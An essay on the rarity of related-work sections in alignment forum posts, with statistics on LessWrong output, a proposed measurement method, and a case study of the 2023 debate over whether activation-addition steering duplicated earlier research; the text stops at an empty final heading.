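# Missing literature reviews and related-work norms in alignment forum posts

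## What is a related-work section, and what do forum posts have in its place?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of it, especially the theoretical work, first appears as posts that authors publish themselves on the websites LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Journal and conference papers take longer to publish because referees who specialize in the subject review them first. Referees expect a paper to have a related-work section, which identifies the closest earlier work and explains how the paper differs from it. Forum posts have no referees and usually no related-work section.

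### How a forum post gets published

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of the Sequences, his essays on human rationality. AI has since become one of its main subjects. According to LessWrong's guide for new users, moderators review every newcomer's first post and first comment before publication. They look for a clear introduction and sound reasoning, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard. Rejected submissions appear on a public page without their authors' usernames, so that anyone can review the moderators' decisions. Once a newcomer's first post is approved, moderators check their work a few more times and then let them publish mostly freely. In *What's Wrong With LessWrong?*, Hashem (2026) thanked the moderators for approving the piece and admitted that their approval somewhat undermined its argument. Under a 2026 policy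 update, the site also automatically rejects posts that score too high for undeclared AI-written text, whether the author is new or established.

One of the moderators' criteria for first posts is close to a related-work requirement. A first post does better if it shows awareness of earlier discussion and builds on it. If the author has missed that discussion, the moderators may reject the post and point to the relevant material. The guide suggests asking beforehand in the site's open threads, where "does LessWrong have anything on that already?" is a normal question. But the earlier discussion is mostly LessWrong's own, so a newcomer can meet the criterion by linking three LessWrong threads, even if the post then rederives a result from a 1970s statistics journal.

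The Alignment Forum is far more selective about who can post. The LessWrong team launched it on 29 October 2018 and runs it on the same database. The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put the effort into a journal or a conference, and the EA Forum's page on the site's history quotes their view that an online forum could do "faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) says that some 50 to 100 members can post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Everyone else submits to a queue and gets a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation for a rejection. Meanwhile, the post appears on LessWrong, whatever the decision. According to a comment on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, researchers wanted this restriction, and almost everyone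 consulted when the Forum was set up said they would stay away from an open one because discussion on open forums is so poor. A member's reputation therefore partly takes the place of a referee's report for everything the member posts afterwards.

The EA Forum, which serves people trying to do as much good as they can, has the lowest barrier to posting. It tells authors that they need nobody's permission, and a moderator checks a first post only to keep out spam. However, *New start here* warns that moderators often move first posts off the default front page for breaking the site's norms. Users can post anything from jotted ideas to polished research, and the forum ranks posts on the front page by how new they are and how many votes they have.

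Readers therefore do most of the judging, after publication. An upvote on LessWrong means that the voter wants to see more of the same, and some users' votes count for more than others', depending on the upvotes they have themselves received. Comments there and on the EA Forum also carry a separate vote for agreement. The Alignment Forum's FAQ lists this "distributed rating of quality" among a forum's advantages and describes it as "peer review", in quotation marks. One participant in the discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts* wrote, tentatively, that comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum did not seem very good at engaging with a post's details, and that typical commenters did not know machine learning well enough to judge the details of papers in the field. An upvote can also show that a post is good without showing whether someone has already published the same result.

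### Citations, related-work sections and literature reviews

A citation identifies another text precisely enough for a reader to find it. Authors cite to back up a fact, acknowledge a debt or dispute a claim, and the reader can't tell which from the citation alone. A related-work section explains how earlier papers relate to the new one, for example that one proved a weaker version of the result and another used the same data but reached the opposite conclusion. A literature review surveys what is known on a question. It can be a work of its own, or it can be the search an author does before writing a related-work section. An author might read eighty papers for the review and discuss only ten of them in the section.

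The most obvious purpose of a related-work section is to credit the people who had the idea, or most of it, first.

A related-work section also marks what is new, which readers cannot easily work out for themselves. Yudkowsky estimated in 2014 that the Sequences contained 60% standard positions, 25% ideas that could be found elsewhere with some effort, and 15% original ideas. He thought the non-boring tone might have fooled people into seeing more originality than there was, according to a footnote in LessWrong's guide, though he also counted the selection and arrangement of the ideas as original. Readers with neither this breakdown nor a background in philosophy or psychology have little chance of guessing which category one of those essays belongs to.

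A related-work section also compares the new work with competing methods. If someone proposes a way to detect lies in a language model's output, readers want to know whether it beats existing detectors, and if the author names none, readers have to find out for themselves. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026), a LessWrong post by a researcher who had pushed for such sections since 2022, says bluntly that a good one often explains why the existing academic work is bad.

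Finally, a related-work section helps readers find earlier work. A researcher who wants to extend a result can use it to find the proofs, the data and the failed attempts, and one who is about to spend six months on a question may discover that somebody has already answered it. Without it, people reinvent published results and methods that they don't know exist. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* reproduces a 2022 draft abstract that attributes both reinvention and posts with unclear core claims to missing citations.

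The requirement is supposed to help authors as well as readers, because an author has to read at least a little similar work to explain how a paper differs from it. The researcher who pushed for the sections in 2022 hoped they would have this effect, but by 2026 had mostly stopped believing it. A professor who commented on an essay by the economist Robin Hanson complained that students mistake the literature review for a classroom exercise in proving what they know. The professor compares a student's new idea to an island off the mainland, and tells the student to build at least a peninsula by connecting the idea to existing work.

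### Hanson's "situate" norm

The essay, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, is about what public intellectuals could learn from academics. He writes that academics have a norm that a paper should "situate" itself within a prior literature. The paper should cite the sources that influenced it and the closest prior work in its topic area, which the author ought to have read and been influenced by. It should then explain fairly how it relates to those works and respond to any points in them that bear on its own theses.

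Hanson's norm is stricter than honesty about one's sources because it requires authors to cite the closest work. An author who has never heard of a rival paper can be honest without citing it, but still violates the norm if a reasonable search would have found it.

Hanson says public intellectuals follow a different rule, which is to mention any other high-profile public intellectuals who have discussed the topic lately and feel free to ignore everyone else. He thinks they write more readably than academics and take on subjects ordinary people care about, including ones that are out of academic fashion. But they regularly repeat what others have said many times before, so their work doesn't accumulate. Academics also have a norm of novelty, which together with their citation norm pushes them to explain what each paper adds to what is already known. Public intellectuals lack this pressure,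 and he thinks that failing is big enough to threaten all their other advantages.

He concedes that the norm has "substantial costs" and that academics often fail to apply it to other disciplines or to low-prestige sources. The extra words can spoil an essay's flow, so he suggests putting them in an appendix or an aside, and he would excuse very short pieces such as posts on X. He also grants that ordinary readers could not easily enforce the norm, but replies that they don't enforce spelling or accurate quotation either, because editors do. This reply is weaker for forums than for newspapers, since an established forum author has no editor.

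Commenters raised a problem that Hanson had left out. One, with 18 years in economics and business research, described a habit of citing sources for every trivial statement, such as seven for the claim that competition with China has increased and ten for the claim that incentives drive behaviour. The commenter admitted to exaggerating, "but not by much". Such padding meets a demand for citations without helping readers see which earlier work is closest.

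Hanson closes the essay by following his own advice. In two sentences, he reports that he looked for someone who had made the point before and found no one, though Richard Posner may say something similar in *Public Intellectuals: A Study of Decline*. This is about the smallest possible situating note, meaning a few sentences in which an author names the closest earlier work and says what is new. It is also rather thin, because Hanson's "maybe" suggests that he had not checked Posner's book, and readers learn where to look but not how the two arguments differ.

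### What forum posts use instead

The most common substitute is the inline link. A commenter on Hanson's essay asked whether hyperlinks already did the job, and got the reply that "mere links aren't enough". A link is an excellent replacement for a citation, since the reader can reach the source in one click (as long as somebody has archived the page). But it doesn't replace the sentence that explains how the post relates to the source. A link may lead to the origin of the idea, a definition or someone who disagrees with it, and the reader has to click to find out which. Links also can't lead to work that the author never looked for.

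Many of the links go to the author's own earlier posts. Alignment researchers often write in sequences, series of posts that build on one another, and linking back lets a reader find definitions and see how the argument developed. But these links cover only the author's past thinking and leave out independent work on the same question. The AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ recommends four sequences as the way into alignment research. According to a comment under the FAQ, one reader who began there in late 2021 took the list quite literally, found the first sequence confusing, and was not immediately aware of anything important outside the four. The commenter calls this just one data point, but it is roughly what one would expect when a set of texts link mostly to each other.

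Forum authors also tell readers how far to trust them, which papers rarely do. LessWrong's culture encourages people to put probabilities on their beliefs. For Draft Amnesty Week, when users publish unfinished work, the EA Forum supplies a ready-made notice that the draft may not be polished, fully thought through or fully fact-checked. Such notes help readers weigh a claim but don't show whether it is new, since an author can be rightly confident in a theorem that someone else proved decades earlier.

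The nearest thing a forum post has to a referee is a commenter who knows the literature and points out what the post has missed. This can work better than refereeing, because it happens in public, within hours, and anyone with the relevant knowledge can do it. But it depends on such a person turning up. The correction also arrives after the first readers have left, and it stays below the post unless the author edits the text. Later corrections are less likely to be noticed. In the discussion under LessWrong's new-user guide, one user thought that comments on old posts are unlikely to be seen or answered, although another said that the site's designers had deliberately made such comments easier to notice.

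LessWrong's guidance for commenters also says that many posts assume background knowledge, that most authors do not want to rehash introductory debates, and that moderators may send a comment elsewhere if it seems to ignore the context. This is reasonable, but an outsider, such as a control theorist who recognises an old result in a new post but does not know the forum's vocabulary, might seem to be ignoring the context.

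### One claim, written three ways

Suppose that a researcher works out when an AI assistant should check with its user before acting. (The researcher and all the earlier works in this example are invented.) Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant's own guess about the user's wishes is wrong, $q$ the probability that the user's answer to a question would mislead it, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong idea, and $c$ the cost of asking. Acting at once costs $pL$ on average. Asking first, and then following the answer, costs $c + qL$. So the assistant should ask when

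$$(p - q)L > c.$$

In the first version, the post ends after this derivation. A reader can check the algebra and dispute the assumptions, but can't tell how much of the rule, if any, is new, and will probably credit the researcher with all of it.

The second version adds a line at the end: "Related: Ames 1987; Brandt 2004; Castillo 2016." A reader can confirm that these works exist and concern the same subject. To learn more, the reader has to read all three, because the list would look the same if Ames had proved the same rule, Brandt had refuted it and Castillo had written about something else.

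The third version has a situating note:

> Ames (1987) derived the rule $pL > c$ for repair technicians who can telephone the customer, assuming the customer's answer is always right. I drop that assumption, which introduces $q$; when $q = 0$, my rule is the same as hers. Brandt (2004) objects that people stop answering when machines ask too often, and I have no reply to that yet.

A reader can open Ames to check whether she assumed reliable customers, then set $q$ to zero and recover her rule. The researcher's remaining claim is the term $q$, and it is easy to test whether it matters. If the assistant has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, and the damage takes 50 minutes to repair while asking takes 2, it should ask under Ames's rule, since 5 is greater than 2. If the user's answers mislead it 8% of the time, the left side falls to 1, so this small addition changes the advice and the assistant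 should go ahead without asking. The reader also learns of an unanswered objection, where the next researcher could reasonably start.

The note may be wrong; perhaps someone allowed for unreliable answers in a 1995 paper. But a commenter who knows that paper can say so in one line, because the researcher has made a definite claim about what is new. The other two versions contain no such claim. Readers can't tell even from the third version how hard the researcher looked, whereas Hanson's "I looked for but did not find" at least lets them know that a search took place.

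## How often do forum posts survey prior work, and how much is there to survey?

Nobody seems to have counted how many forum posts contain a related-work section, or even a note placing the post among earlier work, or published a tally of the posts' references or outside links. The best evidence comes from the researcher who campaigned for related-work sections in 2022. A draft from that year calls them "generally absent" from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In 2026, the researcher recalled a little more mildly that research posts had quite limited sections, if they had any.

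The researcher gives two examples. Neel Nanda's Alignment Forum post about reverse-engineering a neural network that does modular arithmetic had no related-work section. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions (roughly, the idea that very different minds will arrive at the same high-level concepts) cited some physics and statistics but left out similar work in machine learning.

This is weak evidence of how often posts include a related-work section. The researcher was arguing for a norm, and so had a reason to notice the posts that broke it, and two prominent authors may not write like everyone else. The researcher also thinks the field has become more academic since 2022, which may have changed how people write posts. Someone who posts on LessWrong and referees for machine-learning conferences is unlikely to be badly wrong about something this visible, but "generally absent" could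 mean that 2% of posts have a related-work section, or 20%.

### How much there was to read by 2022

The volume of earlier writing is much better documented. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, about 28,250 from LessWrong, and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, the main preprint server in the field. They added blogs, books, wiki entries, newsletter summaries and transcripts of talks, for a total of about 53.5 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need nearly 90 weeks to finish it all, although much of it is comparison material that has little to do with alignment.

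They found that yearly output on the Alignment Forum and arXiv rose from under 20 articles in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. The Alignment Forum only opened in 2018, so part of the rise may reflect a new place to publish. They collected the posts for this analysis on 21 March 2022, so the final year has less than three months of data. Their hand-assembled list of papers was also incomplete. A classifier they trained to find the missing ones picked out 4,621 in arXiv's AI category alone, though it was far from perfect.

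Most Alignment Forum posts had one author or a small team of fewer than five, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the forum didn't let all users list co-authors until 2019, and that papers may credit people who contributed little. Even so, a team can draw on more people's reading than a lone author can, and only one member needs to remember a relevant older paper.

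Theoretical research tended to appear on the forum and applied research on arXiv, so theoretical work was the least likely to be refereed. The prior work it misses may be a theorem known by another name in another discipline. Kirchner and colleagues identified five subject clusters, the largest of which was "alignment foundations", with 988 articles. A few people wrote a disproportionate share of them. Stuart Armstrong wrote 154, Scott Garrabrant 95 and Abram Demski 94. The citation habits of these three people could therefore noticeably change the average for the subfield.

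### Posts and submissions since 2022

Kirchner and colleagues collected their data just before a surge in AI posts on LessWrong. In 2021, none of the site's core subject tags covered more than 30% of its posts. From April 2022, the number of AI posts rose sharply while other subjects held steady, and AI often filled almost the entire front page, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022).

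LessWrong gives a total for each year when it announces the results of its annual review, in which users nominate, review and vote on that year's posts. The figures below cover all subjects and come from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. For 2023 and 2024, the third column leaves out reviewed posts whose votes added up to zero or less.

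| Year | Posts written | Posts with at least one review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,330 | 168 | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 209 | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 196 | 4.1% |

The number of new posts fell by 23% in 2024, but old posts stay online, so the total still grew. If these totals count posts the same way Kirchner and colleagues did, LessWrong had somewhat more than 40,000 posts by the end of 2024. Reviewers covered about one in 25 of that year's posts, and only 94 people wrote reviews, down from 100 the year before.

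No comparable total seems to be available for 2025 or 2026. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, reported in its December 2025 fundraising appeal that users published 748 posts that November. About 212 came from Inkhaven, a residency whose 41 participants had to publish something every day. Everyone else published about 536, a third more than the monthly average for 2024.

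The Inkhaven posts averaged 50 karma (a post's score from readers' votes), against 27.8 for the others. This doesn't show that writing fast makes posts better, because the participants were keen enough on writing to pay to take part. But readers evidently reward posts written to a daily deadline, which leaves very little time for a literature review.

Submissions have grown much faster than published posts. Lightcone reported that the amount of new content had more than tripled, and that much of it broke LessWrong's policy on AI-written text. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon, a moderator, described submissions from new users who said they had awakened some emergent process in a chatbot. Raemon first guessed in 2025 that 10 to 20 people a day were sending these in, then corrected the figure to about 8 after seeing a colleague's table. The figure had once been less than 1. Eight a day is about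 240 a month, equal to 60% of the number of posts LessWrong published in an average month of 2024.

Moderators reject most of this material, so it adds little to what an author has to read, but it takes time from the people who are supposed to point newcomers to earlier discussion. It has also become harder to recognise. Eight months after the first estimate, Raemon was seeing fewer submissions involving awakened chatbots and more machine-learning experiments that looked plausible at a glance. These usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting or how it related to earlier discussion on the site, and moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

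A situating note would supply part of what these submissions lack. If good posts normally had one, its absence would help moderators to spot the bad ones. On the 2022 testimony, though, plenty of good posts don't have one either. (A language model can also write a convincing note in seconds, so the signal might not last.)

### Why the volume matters to an author

If a forum publishes 5,000 posts a year and 1% of them concern an author's topic, the topic gains 50 posts a year. These numbers are invented, but not far from LessWrong's size. At 15 minutes per post, an author who sets aside 10 hours for earlier work can read 40 posts. That is 80% of the literature when the topic is one year old, but 8% when it is ten years old, even though the forum's output stays constant.

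A situating note needs to cover only the few closest works, and an author can rule out most posts by their titles. But skimming titles also takes longer as the number of posts grows. It can miss the closest post if that post uses different words for the same idea, because the title may look irrelevant. Prior work also extends beyond the forum. An author writing about when a machine should defer to a person, for example, may have predecessors in economics, control theory and law.

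The total reading required of a community grows faster than the reading required of any one author. If everyone who writes a post on a topic first reads all the earlier ones, the total reaches 1,225 readings by the fiftieth post and 124,750 by the five-hundredth. Ten times as many posts therefore require about a hundred times as much reading, most of it repeating what others have already read. Even conscientious authors probably wouldn't keep this up voluntarily, so a low rate of related-work sections is roughly what one would expect.

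### How to measure the frequency

Measuring how often forum posts survey prior work, instead of relying on testimony, would take little effort. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists posts by year and month, and Kirchner and colleagues used it to collect posts. Fellows at the Future of Life Foundation scraped every EA Forum post and comment from 2024 and 2025, and they offer to share the data in a post on that forum.

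The sample has to be random, because popular posts may be unusual. It should also contain only posts that present a result, method or argument about AI alignment. A fundraising appeal, an album of songs and an archive of OpenAI emails are near the top of GreaterWrong's list for 2024, and none needs a related-work section.

A post could then be counted as surveying prior work if it names at least one earlier work by someone else and explains, anywhere in the text, how the post relates to it. Searching for the heading "Related work" would be quicker, but it would miss a good note in an introduction and accept a heading with only a bare list underneath. Sequences need their own rule, since the opening post may contain a survey that all the later ones rely on. It would also help to record whether the earlier work comes from the forums or from outside.

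Even this definition is lenient. Wentworth's posts might pass because they cite physics and statistics, although the complaint about them is that they left out machine learning. The pass rate is therefore better read as an upper bound on how many posts explain well how they relate to prior work.

Two people should then code every post without seeing each other's answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they read 200 posts. Both pass 16, both fail 176, and they disagree on 8, with each coder passing 4 that the other failed. They agree on 96% of the posts, which sounds excellent. But each coder passed 10% of the posts, and two people who did so at random would agree 82% of the time ($0.1^2 + 0.9^2$). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

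$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.78.$$

That is respectable, but they disagreed on a third of the 24 posts that at least one of them passed. The definition probably needs another example or two.

Say that they talk through the 8 disputed posts and pass 4 of them. The result is 20 out of 200, or 10%. With $\hat p = 0.1$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

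$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

which runs from about 7% to 15%. A sample of 50 posts with 5 passes would also give 10%, but with an interval from 4% to 21%, so it would do little to settle what "generally absent" means.

The formula treats the posts as independent, but they aren't if a few authors wrote many of them. Twenty posts by one person who never cites anyone are closer to one observation than to twenty. The simplest fix is to sample at most one post per author, though the result then describes authors more than the posts a reader will come across.

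At ten minutes a post, the two coders would need about 67 hours in total. A second sample from a later year could test whether habits have changed since 2022. If 20% of 200 later posts passed, the estimated rise would be 10 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 to 17. However, under the rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, authors don't have to label facts and arguments they found with a language model's help if they write the text themselves. A good situating note from 2026 may therefore reflect less of the author's own reading than one from 2022.

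A comparison with preprints would have to match posts and preprints by topic. Otherwise it would compare the forum's theory with arXiv's applied work, and any gap might reflect the subject rather than the venue. It would be even better to use pairs in which the same people published a post and a preprint about the same result. Most preprints would probably include a related-work section, since researchers often hope to submit them to referees who expect one. To find out whether posts and preprints cite the *right* earlier work, a specialist would have to take some of the pairs, search independently for the closest predecessor, and check whether each post and preprint cites it.

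## What did interpretability posts miss in earlier research?

Interpretability posts are useful to compare with earlier work because specialists have read some of them closely and publicly argued with their authors about what was new. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, developed partly on the Alignment Forum while university researchers published papers on many of the same questions.

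Critics in these arguments often conflate two complaints, that a post omits a relevant citation and that it repeats earlier work. An author can fix a missing citation by adding a paragraph. Duplicated work may have wasted months, although a replication has some value.

### Two ways to add a difference

In May 2023, Alex Turner and four colleagues published "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector" on the Alignment Forum. GPT-2-XL is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "I hate you because", it continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the team's intervention, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". (They disclosed that they had picked this example from 30 attempts, and most of the others from three.)

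GPT-2-XL processes text in 48 layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a layer receives 1,600 numbers called activations, adds something to them and passes them on. To make the model more loving, the team ran it on the word "Love" and recorded the activations entering layer 6. They did the same for "Hate", subtracted these activations from the first set, and multiplied the difference by 5. Then they ran the model on the real prompt, adding the resulting vector to the activations of the first few tokens at layer 6 and leaving the later layers unchanged.

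Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, the preprint that followed the post, describe the general recipe. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{h}^{l}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h}^{l} + c\,(\mathbf{h}^{l}_{+} - \mathbf{h}^{l}_{-}),$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{l}$ stands for the prompt's activations entering layer $l$, $\mathbf{h}^{l}_{+}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{l}_{-}$ for those of the two contrasting prompts, and $c$ for the strength of the push, typically between 3 and 15. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. In one test, a wedding vector added at the best layer put wedding-related words into over 90% of completions, against about 2% without it. The same kind of vector made almost no difference to the model's answers on 29,774 factual sentences.

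Five months before the post, Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had published *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which describes a similar-looking operation on weights. They took a trained model, trained a copy further on some task (fine-tuning), and subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get a "task vector" $\tau$. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) gives the edit as

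$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{PT}} + \lambda\tau, \qquad \tau = \theta_{\text{FT}} - \theta_{\text{PT}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{PT}}$ and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Adding several task vectors can produce one model that does well on all the tasks. Negating a vector can remove unwanted behaviour, such as toxic text.

Each formula adds a multiple of a difference. If a layer computes $W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$ from an input $\mathbf{x}$, adding a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}$ to its output gives $W\mathbf{x} + (\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{v})$, which is the same as adding $\mathbf{v}$ to the bias $\mathbf{b}$. A task vector can also change $W$, which adds a term $\lambda\,\Delta W\,\mathbf{x}$ that varies with the input. Activation addition therefore resembles a very restricted weight edit, except that Turner's team applied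 it at only a few token positions. The methods are related, but a reader who knows one can't predict from the formulas alone how well the other will work.

### The argument in the comments

In a comment reproduced on the Alignment Forum page *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, a user called Dan H asked whether "these sorts of posts" could have more thorough related-work sections. He is evidently the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, since he refers to several of Hendrycks's papers as his own. He wrote that empirical papers usually mention at least ten related works. He had looked for a discussion of task arithmetic and, after many minutes, found one brief sentence in a footnote.

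Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, replied that he had counted about ten related works. Daniel Filan, another forum member, worked out that an odd formatting break made the literature review look as if it ended early. Dan H agreed that he had misread it as mentioning only two works. Turner said the correct number was 14. He had put some in footnotes so that readers would reach the results sooner, and he now moved them into the main text of the appendix.

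So the post had a related-work section, and the complaint about its length was mistaken. But Dan H also complained that the work he considered closest got only one sentence. If the difference was activations versus weights, he wanted a deeper conceptual comparison or, preferably, experiments. One commenter replied that activation addition needs orders of magnitude less data and computation because it skips fine-tuning. Dan H asked whether this reduced performance. David Dalrymple, another participant, agreed that a referee could reasonably ask for a direct comparison, for example at reducing toxicity, and said he would like to see one too.

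The efficiency argument is good, but it depends on whether a fine-tuned model already exists for the task. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* points out that many fine-tuned models are publicly available, so people can reuse them instead of doing the training themselves.

Habryka objected that one of Dan H's own papers did little more than list related papers, with perhaps half a sentence on each. Dan H answered that the amount of comparison should depend on how similar the works are. He said that comparisons with the two closest methods took up about half the text in another of his papers. This is more useful than his original standard of ten citations, and it's hard to meet by padding.

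Turner added a paragraph that called task arithmetic a "dual" version of his method and noted that it requires fine-tuning. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, still could not tell whether the two methods were basically the same and was assuming that they were. Turner replied that they were very different and offered to state explicitly that his method does not change the weights. He added that, ironically, he had written the section with Steinhardt's earlier criticism of LessWrong's prior-work sections in mind.

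### Steinhardt's three literatures

Steinhardt then spent about an hour writing a fuller criticism. He first acknowledged that the post was significantly more thorough than almost everything else on LessWrong. He thought Dan H had focused too much on task arithmetic, and that the closest comparison was with computer vision, where researchers had long steered image models by adding vectors to their internal representations. He also pointed to research on controlling the text language models generate, and on swapping activations inside language models or shifting them in directions found by probes (simple classifiers trained on activations). He believed the post cited something from each of these areas except perhaps controlled generation.

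Steinhardt disputed how Turner's team described their contribution. He saw all this research as variations on the idea that you can control a model by finding a direction and moving its activations or weights along it. He thought the team had adapted some well-explored ideas to a use they cared about. Yet they called activation additions "a new way of interacting with LLMs" in a heading and "brand new" in their conclusion. Steinhardt feared that readers who did not know the literature would believe this.

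He regarded learning a direction and computing it by simple averaging as conceptually similar, because averaging is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent". This can be checked for a probe. Take equal numbers of activations $\mathbf{h}$ from loving and hateful text, label them $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and train a linear classifier $\mathbf{w}$ with the loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}})$. Starting from $\mathbf{w} = 0$ with step size $\eta$, the first step gives

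$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\eta}{4}\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{-}),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{-}$ are the average activations of the two groups. With one text in each group, this is Turner's vector up to a scale factor.

The argument works less well for the paper that Turner's team named as their closest predecessor. Subramani and colleagues had added vectors to the activations of a smaller GPT-2 in 2022, but they found each vector by adjusting it until the model produced a chosen sentence. The first step of that search does not necessarily point along the difference between two prompts. White's 2016 work on image generators is a clearer precedent for the arithmetic. He averaged the representations of smiling faces, subtracted the average for faces that weren't smiling, and used the resulting "smile vector" to add smiles to other pictures.

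| Method | What it changes | Where the vector comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Smile vector (White, 2016) | An image model's internal representation | Average for smiling faces minus average for the others |
| Learned steering vector (Subramani and colleagues, 2022) | A language model's activations | A search for a vector that produces a chosen sentence |
| Task arithmetic (Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) | A model's weights | Fine-tuned weights minus original weights |
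| Activation addition (Turner's team, 2023) | A language model's activations | Activations for one prompt minus those for another |

The post cited all three earlier works and described a 2015 paper on image models as using an approach "very similar to ours". The authors also made a narrower claim than the heading that bothered Steinhardt. They said they were the first to steer a language model this way without using optimization to find the vectors. Neither Dan H nor Steinhardt named an earlier paper that had done exactly that. Judging by their criticism, the authors had found most of the right papers and hadn't duplicated earlier work, but their headings overstated how far they had gone beyond it.

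Steinhardt gave Thomas Kwa as an example of a reader the post might have misled. Kwa had called it "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen". When Dan H pressed him about task arithmetic, Kwa replied that he was also very impressed by that paper but still leaned towards activation vectors, with fairly high uncertainty. He had also given reasons for his enthusiasm that did not depend on the method being new, such as the number of concrete questions it opened up. He is therefore a poor example of a misled reader, although people who knew less may well have been misled.

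Other readers used the comments to suggest several papers that the team of five had not listed. A member of a University of Chicago laboratory mentioned his colleagues' work on editing concepts in image generators. Another commenter recommended a 2022 study of how a model's layers promote particular words, and pointed out that it had found its directions without optimization. A third comment was about a 2022 conference paper that reported building a "Type Vector" from words in a model's vocabulary to tell the model what kind of output to expect. That paper might bear on the claim to be first, but the comment is too short to settle it.

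### From the post to the preprint

The forum announcement, *actadd steering language models without optimization*, describes the August 2023 preprint as the GPT-2 work written up as a full paper with "a few systematic tests". The preprint's account of earlier work changed considerably, though the experiments may have changed only a little.

The post briefly summarizes prior work near the top and puts the full review in an appendix after the conclusion. In the preprint, Turner and colleagues put the related-work section directly after the introduction. They include a table that sorts methods by how they obtain the vector and whether they change weights or activations, with task arithmetic in one column and their own method in the other. They also cite an overview of controlled text generation, apparently the one Steinhardt had linked. The post presents "activation engineering" as a newly coined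 phrase, but the preprint uses it for an approach "pioneered by" Subramani and colleagues and by another team that edited a model's factual knowledge.

They also specify how their method differs. It computes vectors instead of learning them, works on activations instead of weights, lets users specify a direction in ordinary language, and can need as few as two prompts. A critic can dispute each of these points separately, which is much harder with a claim like "a new way of interacting with LLMs". They report that another group independently developed a similar method, although that one needs labelled examples of true and false statements. A literature search can't find unpublished work, so parallel discoveries like this one aren't evidence of careless reading.

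The preprint's wedding and fact-recall tests compare GPT-2-XL with and without steering, so they don't show whether steering works better than task arithmetic, which Dan H had wanted to know. A good related-work section helped readers see that this question was open, but answering it still required an experiment.

### A missing citation and an accusation of duplication

A similar argument arose in April 2024 over a post by Andy Arditi and colleagues about how language models refuse requests. Dan H passed on a comment from Andy Zou, one of his co-authors on the 2023 paper "Representation Engineering". Zou said a section of their paper "shows exactly this" and that the post should cite it.

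Arditi called the request for a citation highly reasonable and the omission "our fault", and his team added a related-work section that cited the paper along with many others. He treated the claim that they had duplicated the work as a separate and serious allegation. According to his note, his first reply dealt only with duplication because the comment did not yet include the sentence asking for a citation.

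Another commenter, who had published earlier work on the same subject, thought the post was new relative to both that work and Zou's because it changed the behaviour with much less damage to the model's coherence and examined an alternative technique more thoroughly. Dan H disputed this, saying that his team had also tried the alternative. The commenter then reread the paper and could not find the kind of weight editing the post described. The citation took days to fix. The disagreement about duplication depended on details that only a few specialists could judge.

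### Where steering research stands

Later researchers ran the kinds of comparison that the 2023 thread lacked. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared many ways of steering language models and found that writing a good prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. But results vary with the task. In experiments on Python and TypeScript code, steering did about as well as fine-tuning.

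Turner's team had also argued that steering saves room in a model's context, the text it can take into account at once, because a vector doesn't take up space as a prompt does. Figures in *On representation steering* weaken this argument. A steering prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds less than 5% to the memory needed to store the context once the context is longer than a few thousand tokens, and less than 1% beyond 16,000 tokens.

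Researchers still use the arithmetic. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues compare average activations when a model does and does not show a trait such as flattery, and use the difference to monitor or change the trait. The 2023 enthusiasm therefore had some basis, but the rival methods that critics wanted in the comparison turned out to be strong. Researchers still don't have a good theory of why steering works in some cases and fails in others.

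### Casper's list of reinventions

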